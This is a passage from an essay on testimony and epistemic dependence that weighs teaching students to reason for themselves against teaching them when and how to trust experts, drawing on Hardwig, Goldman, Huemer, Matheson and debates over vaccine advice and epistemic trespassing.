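# Teaching Reasoning and Teaching Trust in Experts

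## Why people must rely on what others know

Most of what a person believes about medicine, history or the economy comes from other people. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what a person learns by being told, whether from a textbook, a news report or a witness in court. Hardly anyone in the field doubts that testimony can give knowledge, and *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) describes the debate as one over how and when it does. If people have to take so much on the word of others, what should schools teach them to do about it?

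Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, but few could offer any support for this beyond having heard it from a doctor or teacher or read it on a cigarette packet. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten, which reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles between November 1962 and January 1964 with the help of over 150 consultants. *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, records the committee's conclusion that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women. In a 1958 Gallup survey, 44 percent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer, and by 1968, 78 percent did. Very few of the people who changed their minds in those ten years had read the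 articles. Even the committee relied on other researchers' findings and needed outside help to review them.

Someone who believes on these terms that smoking is dangerous is epistemically dependent, meaning that someone else, usually an expert, has the evidence for the belief. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has far more knowledge in a field than most people and the skill to answer new questions in it. He defines a novice as someone who cannot use their own opinions in a field to judge those who claim expertise in it. Everyone, including professors, is a novice in nearly every field.

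Deference is believing something because an expert says so. It is narrower than learning from others in general, a distinction Matheson (2022) draws carefully in *Why Think for Yourself?*. A student defers when she skips the argument in a textbook and takes the author's word for the conclusion. If she works out for herself whether the argument holds, she has relied on the author for the argument but has not deferred.

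### Hardwig's argument

Much of the later discussion starts from *Epistemic Dependence*, a paper by the American philosopher John Hardwig (1985). It opens with a list of things he believed without having evidence for them, starting with smoking and lung cancer, then the state of his carburettor and, further down, the diagnosis of his irregular heartbeat. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

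Hardwig's argument uses two people and a proposition, p. Person A has evidence that gives him good reasons to believe p. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B therefore also has good reasons to believe p, but of an unusual kind, because they are about A. B has grounds for thinking that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about. Learning this does not strengthen the case for p itself. When a patient learns that his cardiologist has test results showing a heart condition, for example, that does not add to the evidence for the condition. If B relies on A's word, and A relies on someone else's, the chain must end with a person who has the evidence, or the whole chain is unsound.

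Hardwig denies that an expert's word is itself evidence, though many readers will think it is. He concedes in a footnote that the dispute depends on delicate questions about what "evidence" means, and adds that most of his paper holds as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

B has not done A's inquiry, and may also lack the training to do it and perhaps the talent to complete that training. Hardwig believed that relativity physics was correct, but his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" made him think he might never be able to obtain the evidence for it. Sometimes B can read A's evidence but cannot assess it. Hardwig thought he could follow studies of how mass media affect voters, but he did not know enough about research methods in social science to tell a good study from a bad one. In the worst case, B cannot understand the evidence at all.

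Hardwig argues by reduction to absurdity that B can still be rational in believing p. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence for it, every advance in specialised knowledge would add to what ordinary people believe irrationally, and a culture would become less rational the more it knew. Hardwig considers this plainly wrong, so he rejects the requirement that believers have the evidence themselves.

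A critic could reply that people ought to believe less, but that would mean having no view on whether cigarettes are dangerous. Still, the argument shows only that dependence can be rational when B has good reasons to think A knows. Most of the practical difficulty is in determining whether B has such reasons in a given case.

Hardwig considers the advice, which he traces to Immanuel Kant, that people should think for themselves. He grants that a talented person could become independent of some experts, perhaps of any single one, but someone who tried to do without all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs. B could instead ask others about A, as a patient sent to a cardiologist can ask other physicians about her. This adds a third person, C, to the formula. B has grounds for thinking that C is well placed to vouch for A, and A is still the only one of the three with evidence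 for p. Hardwig allows that asking around refines B's reliance on experts, and the patient may well choose a better cardiologist this way. But the patient still has no evidence about his own heart, and he now depends on the other physicians' judgment of the cardiologist as well as the cardiologist's judgment of his heart.

Hardwig concludes that where expert opinion exists, the rational layman will usually not make up his own mind, and will accept the experts' dismissal even of objections that still seem good to him. He makes an exception for doubts about the expert as a person, such as whether the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, or is covering for colleagues. These doubts matter more to a layman than to a fellow specialist, because the specialist can test the argument whatever the motives behind it. Hardwig also admits that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the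 layman has no method for deciding between them and should suspend belief if he can.

### Scientists are in the same position

The last part of Hardwig's paper argues that scientists, like the public, rely on what others know. His example is an article in particle physics, three and a half pages long, with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, explained to him how the work was done. The experiment belonged to a series costing perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups to analyse over two million photographs, measure 300,000 interesting events and isolate the 47 they were looking for. One group, which handled about a third of the data, needed about 60 person-years for its share.

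Many of the article's 99 authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Neither group was competent to design, build and maintain the equipment.

Hardwig calls the example extreme, though not very extreme for particle physics, and observes more generally that most footnotes in scholarly work are appeals to authority. Forty years later, in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, Levy (2026) returns to the example of the 99 authors and reports that papers with many authors are now the norm. Levy finds the same division of labour within a single laboratory, where the person who does the statistics typically could not prepare the samples.

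Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows a result when nobody has seen all the evidence for it, and leaves the reader to choose. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the research community as a whole knows the result, but no individual member does. Both answers are uncomfortable for anyone who thinks of knowledge as something each person works out alone.

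Scientists have an advantage over the public in judging how far to trust other scientists in their field. A physicist can compare some of another physicist's claims with what she already knows of the subject, while a novice has no such knowledge to start from. Goldman, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, treats the scientist's problem as separate from the novice's and easier.

### Trust without blindness

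Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons for trusting A, but philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs any. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what someone presents to them as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, illustrates the principle with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane; on Burge's view, the hearer may believe her. Richard Foley similarly grants a basic authority to other people's opinions, even when the hearer knows nothing about their reliability. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls such a blanket right a "charter for the gullible and undiscriminating" and says that a hearer should always assess the speaker. For her, this mostly means staying alert, often without conscious effort, for signs of lying or error. If there are none, people may take a stranger's word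 about her name or what she had for breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a problem for each view. Requiring positive reasons seems to prevent three-year-olds from learning anything from their parents, whose reliability they have had no chance to check, while default trust seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The dispute is still open, but it matters less where experts are concerned. Fricker does not presume that speakers are competent on subjects about which people are often wrong, and Goldman points out that a default right to believe is no help when two speakers contradict each other, since the hearer cannot believe both.

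Goldman asks whether a layperson, while remaining a layperson, can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another when the two disagree. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem, and he stipulates that time, cost or ability will keep the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime and has no opinion of his own about it, but he may be able to find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can run similar checks on people who claim to know a subject rather than to have witnessed an event.

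In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig described trust in experts as blind. Goldman objects that if it were really blind, a layperson could never be rational in trusting an expert, and he thinks a layperson can be. The novice usually lacks the expert's own reasons for a conclusion (R), but may have different reasons (R*) for believing that this expert has good reasons, or better ones than her rival. Goldman claims only that a novice can have R*, not that R* is always available or easy to come by.

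As a criticism of the 1985 paper this is a little unfair, because R* is just what the formula about A and B describes. The two philosophers differ over how much of it a novice can collect. Hardwig thought that a layman asking the right questions would catch only the more obvious quacks, and would generally need to know what doctors know in order to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use, without claiming that there are no others:

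1. The arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's.
2. Agreement from other experts with one side or the other.
3. Appraisals of the two by people able to judge their expertise, including formal credentials.
4. Evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question.
5. The experts' past track records.

Some philosophers doubt that novices need to do any of this. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) imagines Ted, who believes whatever he reads in his online sources and knows nothing about their quality. If the sources are bad, Ted will pick up false beliefs. We could help him judge sources better or give him better sources, and Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the second may be no harder. Schools already provide good sources when they hire qualified teachers and choose accurate books, so that pupils can trust what they hear and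 read. This is a fair argument against the idea that blind trust is bad in itself, but it depends on somebody competent choosing the sources, and schools can't keep doing that for people who have left.

### Two aims for teaching

Goldman ends his paper by asking what kinds of education could make novices substantially better at appraising expertise, but he does not answer. Teaching students to think for themselves is a more familiar goal, and Matheson notes that it is one of the primary goals of education. He also distinguishes questions directly about a matter, such as whether human activity is changing the climate, from questions about whom to trust on that matter, which shows how the two goals differ.

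One aim for a school is to teach reasoning, so that students can weigh the evidence and arguments on a question and reach their own answer. Another is to teach trust in experts, meaning the skill of working out who is in a position to know and how far to believe them. Which deserves more teaching time depends partly on what education is for, and philosophers of education disagree about that too. Marabini and Moretti's *Goldman and Siegel on the epistemic aims of education* describes Goldman as holding that education essentially aims at true beliefs, and Harvey Siegel as holding that it also aims at critical thinking and rational belief, independently of the truths they lead to. On Goldman's view, the choice depends on which kind of teaching leaves students with more true beliefs, whereas Siegel's view gives schools a reason to teach reasoning even where deference would get the right answer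 more often.

In a lesson on smoking, students would learn under the first aim how a survey can link a disease to a habit, and what else might explain the link. Under the second, they would learn who nominated the committee's ten members and why Terry ruled out anyone who had already taken a stand on tobacco. The tobacco industry's lobbying arm was among those invited to nominate members.

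## Deciding whether to trust an expert or work it out yourself

A student who can both weigh evidence and judge experts still has to decide which of the two a question calls for. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that on public controversies an ordinary person should hardly ever rely on her own weighing of the evidence. He imagines someone who wants a true belief about abortion, gun control or evolution, and who would rather have no belief than a false one. Experts have published their views where she can easily find them, and she has no unusual talent or evidence that they lack. She can choose between three strategies:

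1. Credulity: she finds out what most experts believe, ideally from a poll, and believes it too.
2. Skepticism: she gives up on the answer and suspends judgement straight away.
3. Critical thinking: she gathers the arguments and evidence from all sides, assesses them herself, and believes whatever they seem to support. If she forms no clear impression, she suspends judgement.

Huemer uses "credulity" to mean only following the majority of experts, without its usual sense of believing too easily. His definition of critical thinking is unusually strict, since it requires people to consider an expert's reasons but give no weight to the fact that an expert holds the view. Introductory textbooks commonly tell students to make up their own minds in this way. Few people would give that advice to a friend with chronic abdominal pains, and Huemer asks what makes public controversies different.

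### The argument in steps

Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, reduces Huemer's argument to two premises: critical thinking about an issue is responsible only if it is the most reliable strategy available, and it is not the most reliable strategy for public controversies. Huemer supports the second premise by considering what could happen to the critical thinker when experts agree and when they disagree.

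When experts agree, as they do about evolution and creationism, a student does at least as well by adopting their view as by working through the evidence herself. If she works through it and reaches the same view, she is no more likely to be right than if she had simply adopted it. If she reaches a different view, she is probably wrong, since each expert is at least as likely to be right as she is, and the whole community is even more likely to be. If she cannot decide, she has probably overlooked something and missed a true belief, unless she demands much more evidence than most experts do before believing something.

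Suppose experts disagree, as Huemer says they do about gun control. If the student ends up undecided, she could have suspended judgement at the start and saved the effort. If she forms a view, she has reason to distrust it, because people with more knowledge and time have failed to settle the question. Skepticism is therefore her best strategy. How large a majority should count as agreement depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with missing a truth.

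Huemer also applies the usual advice to the professors who give it. In his example, a professor has no time to study whether moral claims can be true. An undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course comes to office hours and says he has studied the matter thoroughly and that non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that moral judgements do not state facts) is correct. Hardly any professor would take his word for it. But if the student's methods are too unreliable to convince the professor, why should they convince the student? The professor may know that many others have used the same methods and reached conflicting conclusions, but the student should be just as worried by this if someone told him. This is hard to answer well for questions that divide philosophers. The puzzle doesn't arise for easier questions, because a professor would believe a student who had checked the date of a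 book.

A student could compromise by weighing the experts' opinions together with her own assessment. Huemer grants that an ideal reasoner would expect to gain from the extra information, but he replies that real people give their own impressions too much weight, and that hers should count for very little among those of many experts. Another suggestion is that critical thinking trains future academics. Huemer replies that few philosophy students will become philosophers, and that a later benefit would not make a student's present belief rational. The most awkward objection is that most experts on reasoning recommend critical thinking, so a reader who practises credulity should reject his paper. Huemer answers that he is writing for those experts, who must judge the argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it. This is consistent, but it implies that a lay reader who follows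 his advice should disbelieve his conclusion until philosophers accept it.

He does accept that thinking for oneself is sometimes better. Nobody publishes expert opinions on a decision in someone's private life, so there are none to adopt. On a public issue, thinking for oneself can be better if something makes the experts less able than ordinary people to think critically about it, or if the experts have generally not tried. The student needs good reason to believe that one of these conditions holds. Pointing out that experts may be biased is not enough, because ordinary people may be just as biased.

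### What the weaker judge adds

Huemer illustrates his argument with two measuring devices, one accurate 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Someone who can use only one should choose the more accurate device, even if the other is her own eyesight. But a student can usually both consult an expert and reason for herself, so it is worth working out what her own less reliable reasoning adds.

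Take 100 yes/no questions on which an expert is right 80 percent of the time and a learner 60 percent. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On average, the results are:

| | Learner right | Learner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 48 | 32 |
| Expert wrong | 12 | 8 |

The learner and the expert disagree on 44 questions, and the expert is right on 32 of these, or about 73 percent. They agree on 56 and are both right on 48 of these, or about 86 percent. A learner who always kept the expert's answer would get 80 right, while one who switched to her own answer whenever they disagreed would get 60. She should therefore keep the expert's answer in both cases, but be more confident in it when her own reasoning agrees.

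The change in confidence can affect a decision. Someone who wanted to be 85 percent sure before acting could act if she and the expert agreed, but should look for another opinion if they disagreed. Huemer dismisses the compromise too quickly when there is only one expert, though his argument is stronger when many agree. If five such experts reached the same answer independently, the odds in its favour would be 1,024 to 1, and a dissenting learner would reduce them only to about 683 to 1.

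The numbers also illustrate his worry about bias. A learner who is right 60 percent of the time but thinks she is right 90 percent of the time would overrule the expert in every disagreement, and get 20 fewer answers right in every 100 than if she had deferred. Pongiglione (2026) uses "epistemic hubris" to describe people who wrongly believe they are experts and behave as experts. She distinguishes them from non-experts who think critically and are better informed than most people.

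The example depends on its assumptions. A learner who studies from the expert's textbook will repeat some of the expert's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The 60 percent is also an average, and a learner may be almost certain about a particular point, for example that a column of figures does not add up. Vaidya notes that even a novice can find a counterexample that an experienced theorist has missed. The novice should then be able to show it to the theorist, who can better judge whether it works.

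The gap between 80 and 60 is also an assumption. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, Mizrahi uses studies of expert performance to argue that expert opinion is not significantly more likely to be true than novice opinion. If that were true of all expert opinion, Huemer's argument would fail. Seidel disputes Mizrahi's claim, and reports that another critic, Hinton, thinks the evidence is only about experts' predictions. On Hinton's reading, a novice has reason to be wary of an economist's forecast, but not of a chemist's account of what caffeine is made of.

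### Critical thinking about whom to believe

Credulity is harder than it sounds, because the student has to work out who the relevant experts are and, if there is no poll, what most of them think. Vaidya argues that this already counts as critical thinking on most accounts, and credits Juho Ritola with the fullest discussion of the point, in a defence of what Ritola calls reasonable credulity. If sensible credulity is responsible and requires some critical thinking, then that much critical thinking must be responsible too.

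This refutes the claim that a student should not think critically at all, but it doesn't change most of the practical advice. A student who has thought hard about whom to believe on evolution still takes the biologists' word for it. Matheson reports that Huemer thinks it is easier to identify the experts than to answer the question itself. Huemer's reason is that trials call experts to testify about the matter in dispute, not about who the experts are. This comparison slightly overstates the jurors' role in identifying experts, since a judge decides who may testify as one. Still, it may well be easier to find out that biologists accept evolution than to assess the fossil record.

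*Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013), a conference paper from the University of Windsor, objects that real critical thinkers do not reject all reliance on intellectual authority, and that Huemer's idea of responsibility is far too individualistic. The alternative can be hard to explain to students. In *The Problem with Percy*, Bailin describes a graduate student, Percy, whose first draft listed everything anyone had ever said about his topic but included no reflections of his own. After much discussion about the need to reach his own conclusion, Percy replied, "Oh, so you want our opinion!" He had gone from reporting authorities to offering an opinion without assessing what the authorities said.

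Siegel emphasizes critical thinking but leaves room for trust. Marabini and Moretti report that Goldman, Siegel's opponent on this point, argued that teachers cannot give reasons for everything they assert, because reason-giving has to end somewhere, so students must take some claims on trust. In *Truth, Thinking, Testimony and Trust*, Siegel (2003) accepts this for very young children but says that older students usually have reasons to trust their teachers. They can see that other adults treat the teacher as an expert, and over a term of algebra they watch her explain new material and answer unexpected questions. Even in first grade, Siegel's daughter had a reason to trust her teacher on arithmetic, because she could see that a trick for adding nines gave the right answers.

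Marabini and Moretti doubt that reasons for trusting an expert are as free of testimony as Siegel thinks, since children learn from other people what an expert or a credential is. They suggest a weaker requirement, that a student's reasons for trusting a teacher be independent of that teacher's own word, so another teacher's recommendation can count. This seems right, and a student who defers on such grounds is still guided by reasons. It also brings Siegel's view close to the formula in Hardwig's paper, where one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons.

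### Values other than reliability

Huemer's other premise, that only the most reliable strategy is responsible, is easier to attack. Siegel asks which student a school has educated better, one who reaches a true belief without justification or one who thinks carefully and reaches a false belief. He thinks educators clearly prefer the careful student and concludes that critical thinking has value apart from the truths it leads to. Marabini and Moretti reply that teachers might value the careful student's false belief only as a sign of an ability that will find truths later. They then repair the argument by imagining that both students have unknowingly spent their lives in a computer simulation, where even careful thinking about the world produces mostly false beliefs. If the careful student's answer still seems better than a guess, its value cannot come from leading to truth.

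Even if the repaired argument works, it does not count against deferring to experts. It compares a careful thinker with a lucky guesser, but someone who follows experts for good reasons is not guessing, and her belief is justified as well as probably true.

Vaidya looks for the missing value in what he calls a critical identity, the part of a person's psychology with which she evaluates information. It includes her skills in logic and the values she has chosen to care about. For example, she might check the arguments about a proposed flat tax for errors and also ask how the tax would affect people of different classes. Vaidya adds that democracies seek their citizens' free assent to policy. In his sense, a citizen assents when she understands the premises and the conclusion, thinks the premises support the conclusion, and voluntarily believes the conclusion because of the premises. He distinguishes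 this from mere agreement, in which someone goes along with a policy without considering it.

This standard is demanding if citizens must understand the science behind every policy, since very few could then assent to a vaccination programme. It becomes manageable if they can use "most immunologists think the vaccine is safe" as a premise. A citizen could then defer to immunologists about the vaccine's safety and still think for herself about whether the government should require it.

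Vaidya also worries that if everyone deferred wherever experts existed, there would eventually be no experts left. Huemer's advice is for ordinary people, so experts may still think for themselves, but they have to learn to do so before they become experts. His reply that few philosophy students become philosophers is weaker when applied to schools. A school cannot tell which pupils will become chemists or doctors, so it has a reason to let all of them practise, even on questions where the textbook's answer is more reliable than the pupils' own.

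### What deference can leave out

A student who defers to an expert may learn the truth without understanding it. Matheson describes Dana, a logic student whose professor has told her that one of De Morgan's laws is valid. (One of these laws says that "not both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B".) Dana believes it, and may even know it, on the professor's word. One night she thinks it through and sees why the two statements are equivalent. Most philosophers Matheson discusses hold that nobody could have simply given her this understanding, although a good teacher can make it easier to achieve. He notes that some disagree.

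Understanding also helps people handle new evidence. Matheson's second example is Bill, who was told by a reliable source that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that a set of studies was seriously flawed. He does not know whether his source relied on them, so he cannot tell whether to change his mind. If he had also looked at the evidence, he could have recognised the studies.

Trying to work out an answer can be useful even when the attempt fails. Carl, another of Matheson's characters, reads up on climate change but is too weak in statistics to see how the data support the scientists' conclusion. He still believes it because the scientists agree, and he has learned what kinds of evidence matter and the limits of his own abilities. Pam spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers are so divided on the question that she is not justified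 in believing her own answer, but she now understands the debate. On the other hand, a hockey fan who hears a statistic about Wayne Gretzky from a credible broadcaster would waste his time adding up the box scores.

None of these benefits is a reason to reject the experts' answer. Matheson argues only against "mere" deference, in which a person accepts the answer without thinking about it. Dana could believe her professor on Monday and work out the proof on Thursday. This is the compromise Huemer rejected, except that here the thinking is meant to produce understanding rather than improve the verdict.

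#### Autonomy

"Autonomy" can mean either refusing to depend on others or depending on them sensibly, and the case against deference is much stronger on the first meaning. Matheson's *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes the Maverick, who insists on figuring out everything for himself and so cuts himself off from most of what people know. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that even if complete independence were an ideal, that wouldn't mean people should try to approach it, just as an ideal state might not be worth pursuing if it required a bloody revolution.

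Ahlstrom-Vij is more sympathetic to Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's account, in which an autonomous person lets others guide her when appropriate and is cautious or trusting as the circumstances require. Matheson similarly describes autonomy as a disposition, motivated by a love of truth, to judge well when to rely on one's own thinking and when to rely on other people's. Deference does not threaten autonomy in this sense. Siegel wants education to free students' minds even from constraints that education itself has put there. A student could have that freedom and still trust her doctor, provided she was able to ask whether the trust was deserved.

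Insisting on checking can even be a fault. Matheson thinks a man wrongs his partner if she tells him the dogs have already eaten and he refuses to believe it until he has seen the evidence. Getting a second opinion before a serious medical procedure is different, because the stakes justify wanting more certainty, and the patient can still believe the first doctor.

#### Moral judgement

Deferring to experts is most doubtful on moral questions. Alison Hills, whom Matheson quotes, says that understanding why an action is wrong requires grasping how the reasons make it wrong, not just knowing what the reasons are. A child who relies only on her teacher's word that bullying is wrong has a true belief, but she may not recognise a kind of bullying the teacher never mentioned.

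It is also unclear who the moral experts are. Vaidya cites experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of moral scenarios substantially affected philosophers' judgements of them, even among those with doctorates in ethics. If a moral expert's judgement should not depend on the order of the questions, these philosophers do not meet that standard. Even if there were moral experts, novices would struggle to identify them. Michael Cholbi observes that a client can judge an investment adviser by her profits but has no comparable way to tell whether moral advice was good. Martha Nussbaum also objects on political grounds that asking citizens to defer to philosophers in court on basic questions of justice conflicts with respect for citizens' different views of a good life.

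Vaidya concludes that Huemer's argument fails for controversies that depend on values. If there are no experts on value, the argument does not apply. If there are such experts, they disagree, and the argument would require people to suspend judgement on a great many of the questions that guide how they live. Vaidya admits that he does not separately defend the claim that these experts disagree. He takes it to follow from calling an issue controversial.

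Ruling out moral testimony altogether would be a mistake. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that a person can respond properly to a moral reason she knows only from someone else. People who reject this and also trust themselves too much risk damaging their ability to deliberate together. For example, a manager might have to take an employee's word that a joke was demeaning before he can see why. If he won't act until he sees it for himself, the delay harms the employee.

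### Sorting questions

These arguments suggest a rule that a student could use:

1. Break the question into parts, since most practical questions mix facts with values and with the details of someone's life.
2. If some people know far more than you about a part, and most of them agree, defer to them. Think it through as well if you want to understand the answer or if a mistake would be costly, but let your thinking change your confidence and not the answer.
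3. If those people disagree and no view has a clear majority, leave that part open. If you have to act anyway, go by your best guess and prefer a choice that you can undo.
4. If nobody knows more than you, or if the part depends on what to value, reason it out and ask other people what you may have missed.
5. Make an exception to the second step only if you have specific evidence that the experts are less able than you to think clearly about the matter, or have not tried.

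The rule needs one addition for fields where only experts can recognise other experts. Matheson says novices in these fields have no option but to think for themselves. Leaving the question open seems safer unless the decision is urgent, because a novice who cannot recognise expertise in a field is unlikely to reason well about it.

Huemer's friend with abdominal pains, for example, should defer to doctors on the diagnosis and on how often an operation succeeds. If the doctors disagree about the diagnosis, he should treat it as open and ask whether another test could settle it before he agrees to anything irreversible. He has to work out for himself whether a likely cure is worth a month off work and a small risk of serious harm, because that depends on how much the pain affects his life.

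Some questions are personal, such as whether a woman should give up her job to care for her ill, elderly mother. No expert has studied her family, so she has to reason out the decision herself. She should still defer to her mother's doctor on how the illness is likely to progress, and to a benefits adviser on what financial help is available. A close friend may also be a better judge than she is of how well she would cope at home.

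When judging a proposed gun law, the student could start with Vaidya's example of a factual question, whether countries with gun control have fewer accidental deaths. If most researchers agree on the answer, she should accept it. If they disagree about whether this particular law would reduce murders, she should leave that question open, however strongly she feels about guns. She has to work out for herself how to weigh lives saved against liberty and the right to self-defence. If she has to vote before the researchers agree, she can go by her best guess about the law's effects and revise that guess when better evidence comes in.

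## Finding out who is an expert and whether they are honest

A person who has decided to defer on a question still has to find someone worth deferring to, and what she should look for depends on what an expert is. Under Goldman's definition, an expert's superior knowledge must consist of true beliefs and her skill must lead to true answers. Doing better than most people is not enough, because in a field where nearly everyone is badly mistaken, someone who has avoided a few common mistakes may still know very little.

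Goldman also distinguishes a strong sense of "expert" from a weak one. Suppose two economists have read every study of the minimum wage and know what each leading researcher thinks, but disagree on most of the main questions. Both are experts in the weak sense because they know the evidence and the state of the debate, but an economist must be largely right about those questions to be an expert in the strong sense. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert in either sense, and a novice usually hears about reputation first.

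Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, objects that truth-based definitions count some non-experts as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and immediately answers any question Max asks. Max can therefore give true answers in any area of mathematics, but he is still not a mathematician. Goldman might reply that asking Andrew is not the kind of skill he meant, although his definition allows experts to look things up. Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more of the field's evidence than most people at the time, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent enough as a result. By this definition, Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his day, even though he thought the sun went round the earth. Franz Gall, who judged people's personalities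 by the shape of their skulls, was never an expert, because nobody can do that competently.

Some philosophers define experts by what they do for others. On Christian Quast's definition, as Grundmann presents it, an expert can help laypeople form true beliefs. But a brilliant researcher may be bad at explaining her work, and a good teacher need not be an expert. Michel Croce suggests instead that experts are people who can help a discipline make progress. This excludes wine experts, who have no scientific discipline to advance, and includes mathematicians who have greatly helped biology without being biologists. Croce's definition would also exclude the college teacher, mentioned in Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?*, who understands a subject well but lacks the creativity to add to it.

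A novice who accepted Quast's definition might look for whoever explains things most clearly, which is risky, since people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Under Grundmann's definition, she would ask whether someone has access to a field's evidence and has learned its methods, and whether that person's judgements are reliable. She can often answer the first question, for example by finding out that the person works as a scientist, but the second is much harder to answer.

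Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority, experts are easy to find, but some will be misinformed, biased or lying, so it would be a mistake to defer to all of them. If being an expert instead requires reliably getting things right, deferring to experts is sound advice but hard to follow, because checking whether people were right seems to take knowledge that a novice lacks. Worsnip suggests a compromise in which people treat publicly recognized authorities as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. Fileva similarly tells laypeople to go by training, employment and professional recognition, and Grundmann would have them presume that working scientists have at least minimal expertise until they learn that something has gone wrong.

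### Does public trust make someone an authority?

In 2025 the journal *Diametros* published an exchange on whether experts' authority depends partly on the public's opinion of them. *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) had started the exchange by discussing a disagreement over Covid vaccines. In September 2021 the committee that advises the UK government on vaccines declined to recommend them for all healthy 12-to-15-year-olds. It cited an association with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and judged the margin of benefit too small. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend the vaccines, and the UK government authorised them a few days after the committee's decision. Giubilini and colleagues doubt that Goldman's five sources of evidence would have helped a parent choose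 between the two groups of experts, who had similar credentials and many colleagues who agreed with them. They argue that on matters affecting the public, nobody can be an expert unless the public trusts them as one, and that to deserve this trust, experts should be open about uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their advice.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that a person with a better view of something is better placed to describe it, whether or not anyone listens. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. Watson asks how many people would have to trust someone before that person became an authority, and what would happen if large parts of the public trusted creationists and Darwinists equally. He also imagines a reader of old manuscripts who finds the defenders of miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad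 air, humbler and more open than the defenders of germ theory. Their humility and openness would be no reason to believe them about disease. Openness can even reduce trust. When climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia became public, many people mistook ordinary scientific practice for misconduct.

For a student's purposes, Watson's argument is stronger. A student wants to know whom she ought to believe, and she can't learn that from how many other people trust an expert. Giubilini and colleagues are more convincing about policy, since a vaccination programme will fail if the public ignores competent advisers. Their advice about openness is also useful to a novice, who can check more of what an expert says when the expert states her values and doubts. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions,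 where most people encounter expertise.

### Which field the question belongs to

A credibility cue is evidence about someone's expertise or honesty that a novice can check without knowing the field, such as a degree or a record of fraud. Cues are only useful once the novice knows which field to look in. One way to find the right field is to ask what somebody would have to study to answer her question.

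Many questions belong to more than one field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) calls these "hybridized" questions. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Fileva, writing in April 2020, considers the Covid lockdowns. Epidemiologists could say how isolation would affect the spread of the virus, but they were not experts on its economic costs or on depression among people who live alone. They were also not trained to weigh these harms against each other. Even if every epidemiologist had favoured a lockdown, part of their advice would have been non-expert opinion.

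The vaccine decision in the UK had a similar structure. The committee considered medical benefits and risks, while the government also considered disruption to schooling and its effects on children. Watson points out that these two bodies were answering different questions, whereas the British committee and the American officials disagreed about the same question. *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice*, another 2025 paper in the exchange, goes further and argues that scientific dissent was less of an issue than uncertainty about which benefits should count, and for whom. A parent who treated the whole affair as a dispute about vaccine science would have relied on scientists to settle a question they could only partly answer.

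### Whether the person works in it

Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers tested the high-dose therapies and did not find the promised effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers helped fund his campaign for the vitamin. Anyone who checked only whether Pauling was a great scientist would have correctly concluded that he was, and might have trusted his claims about vitamin C as a result.

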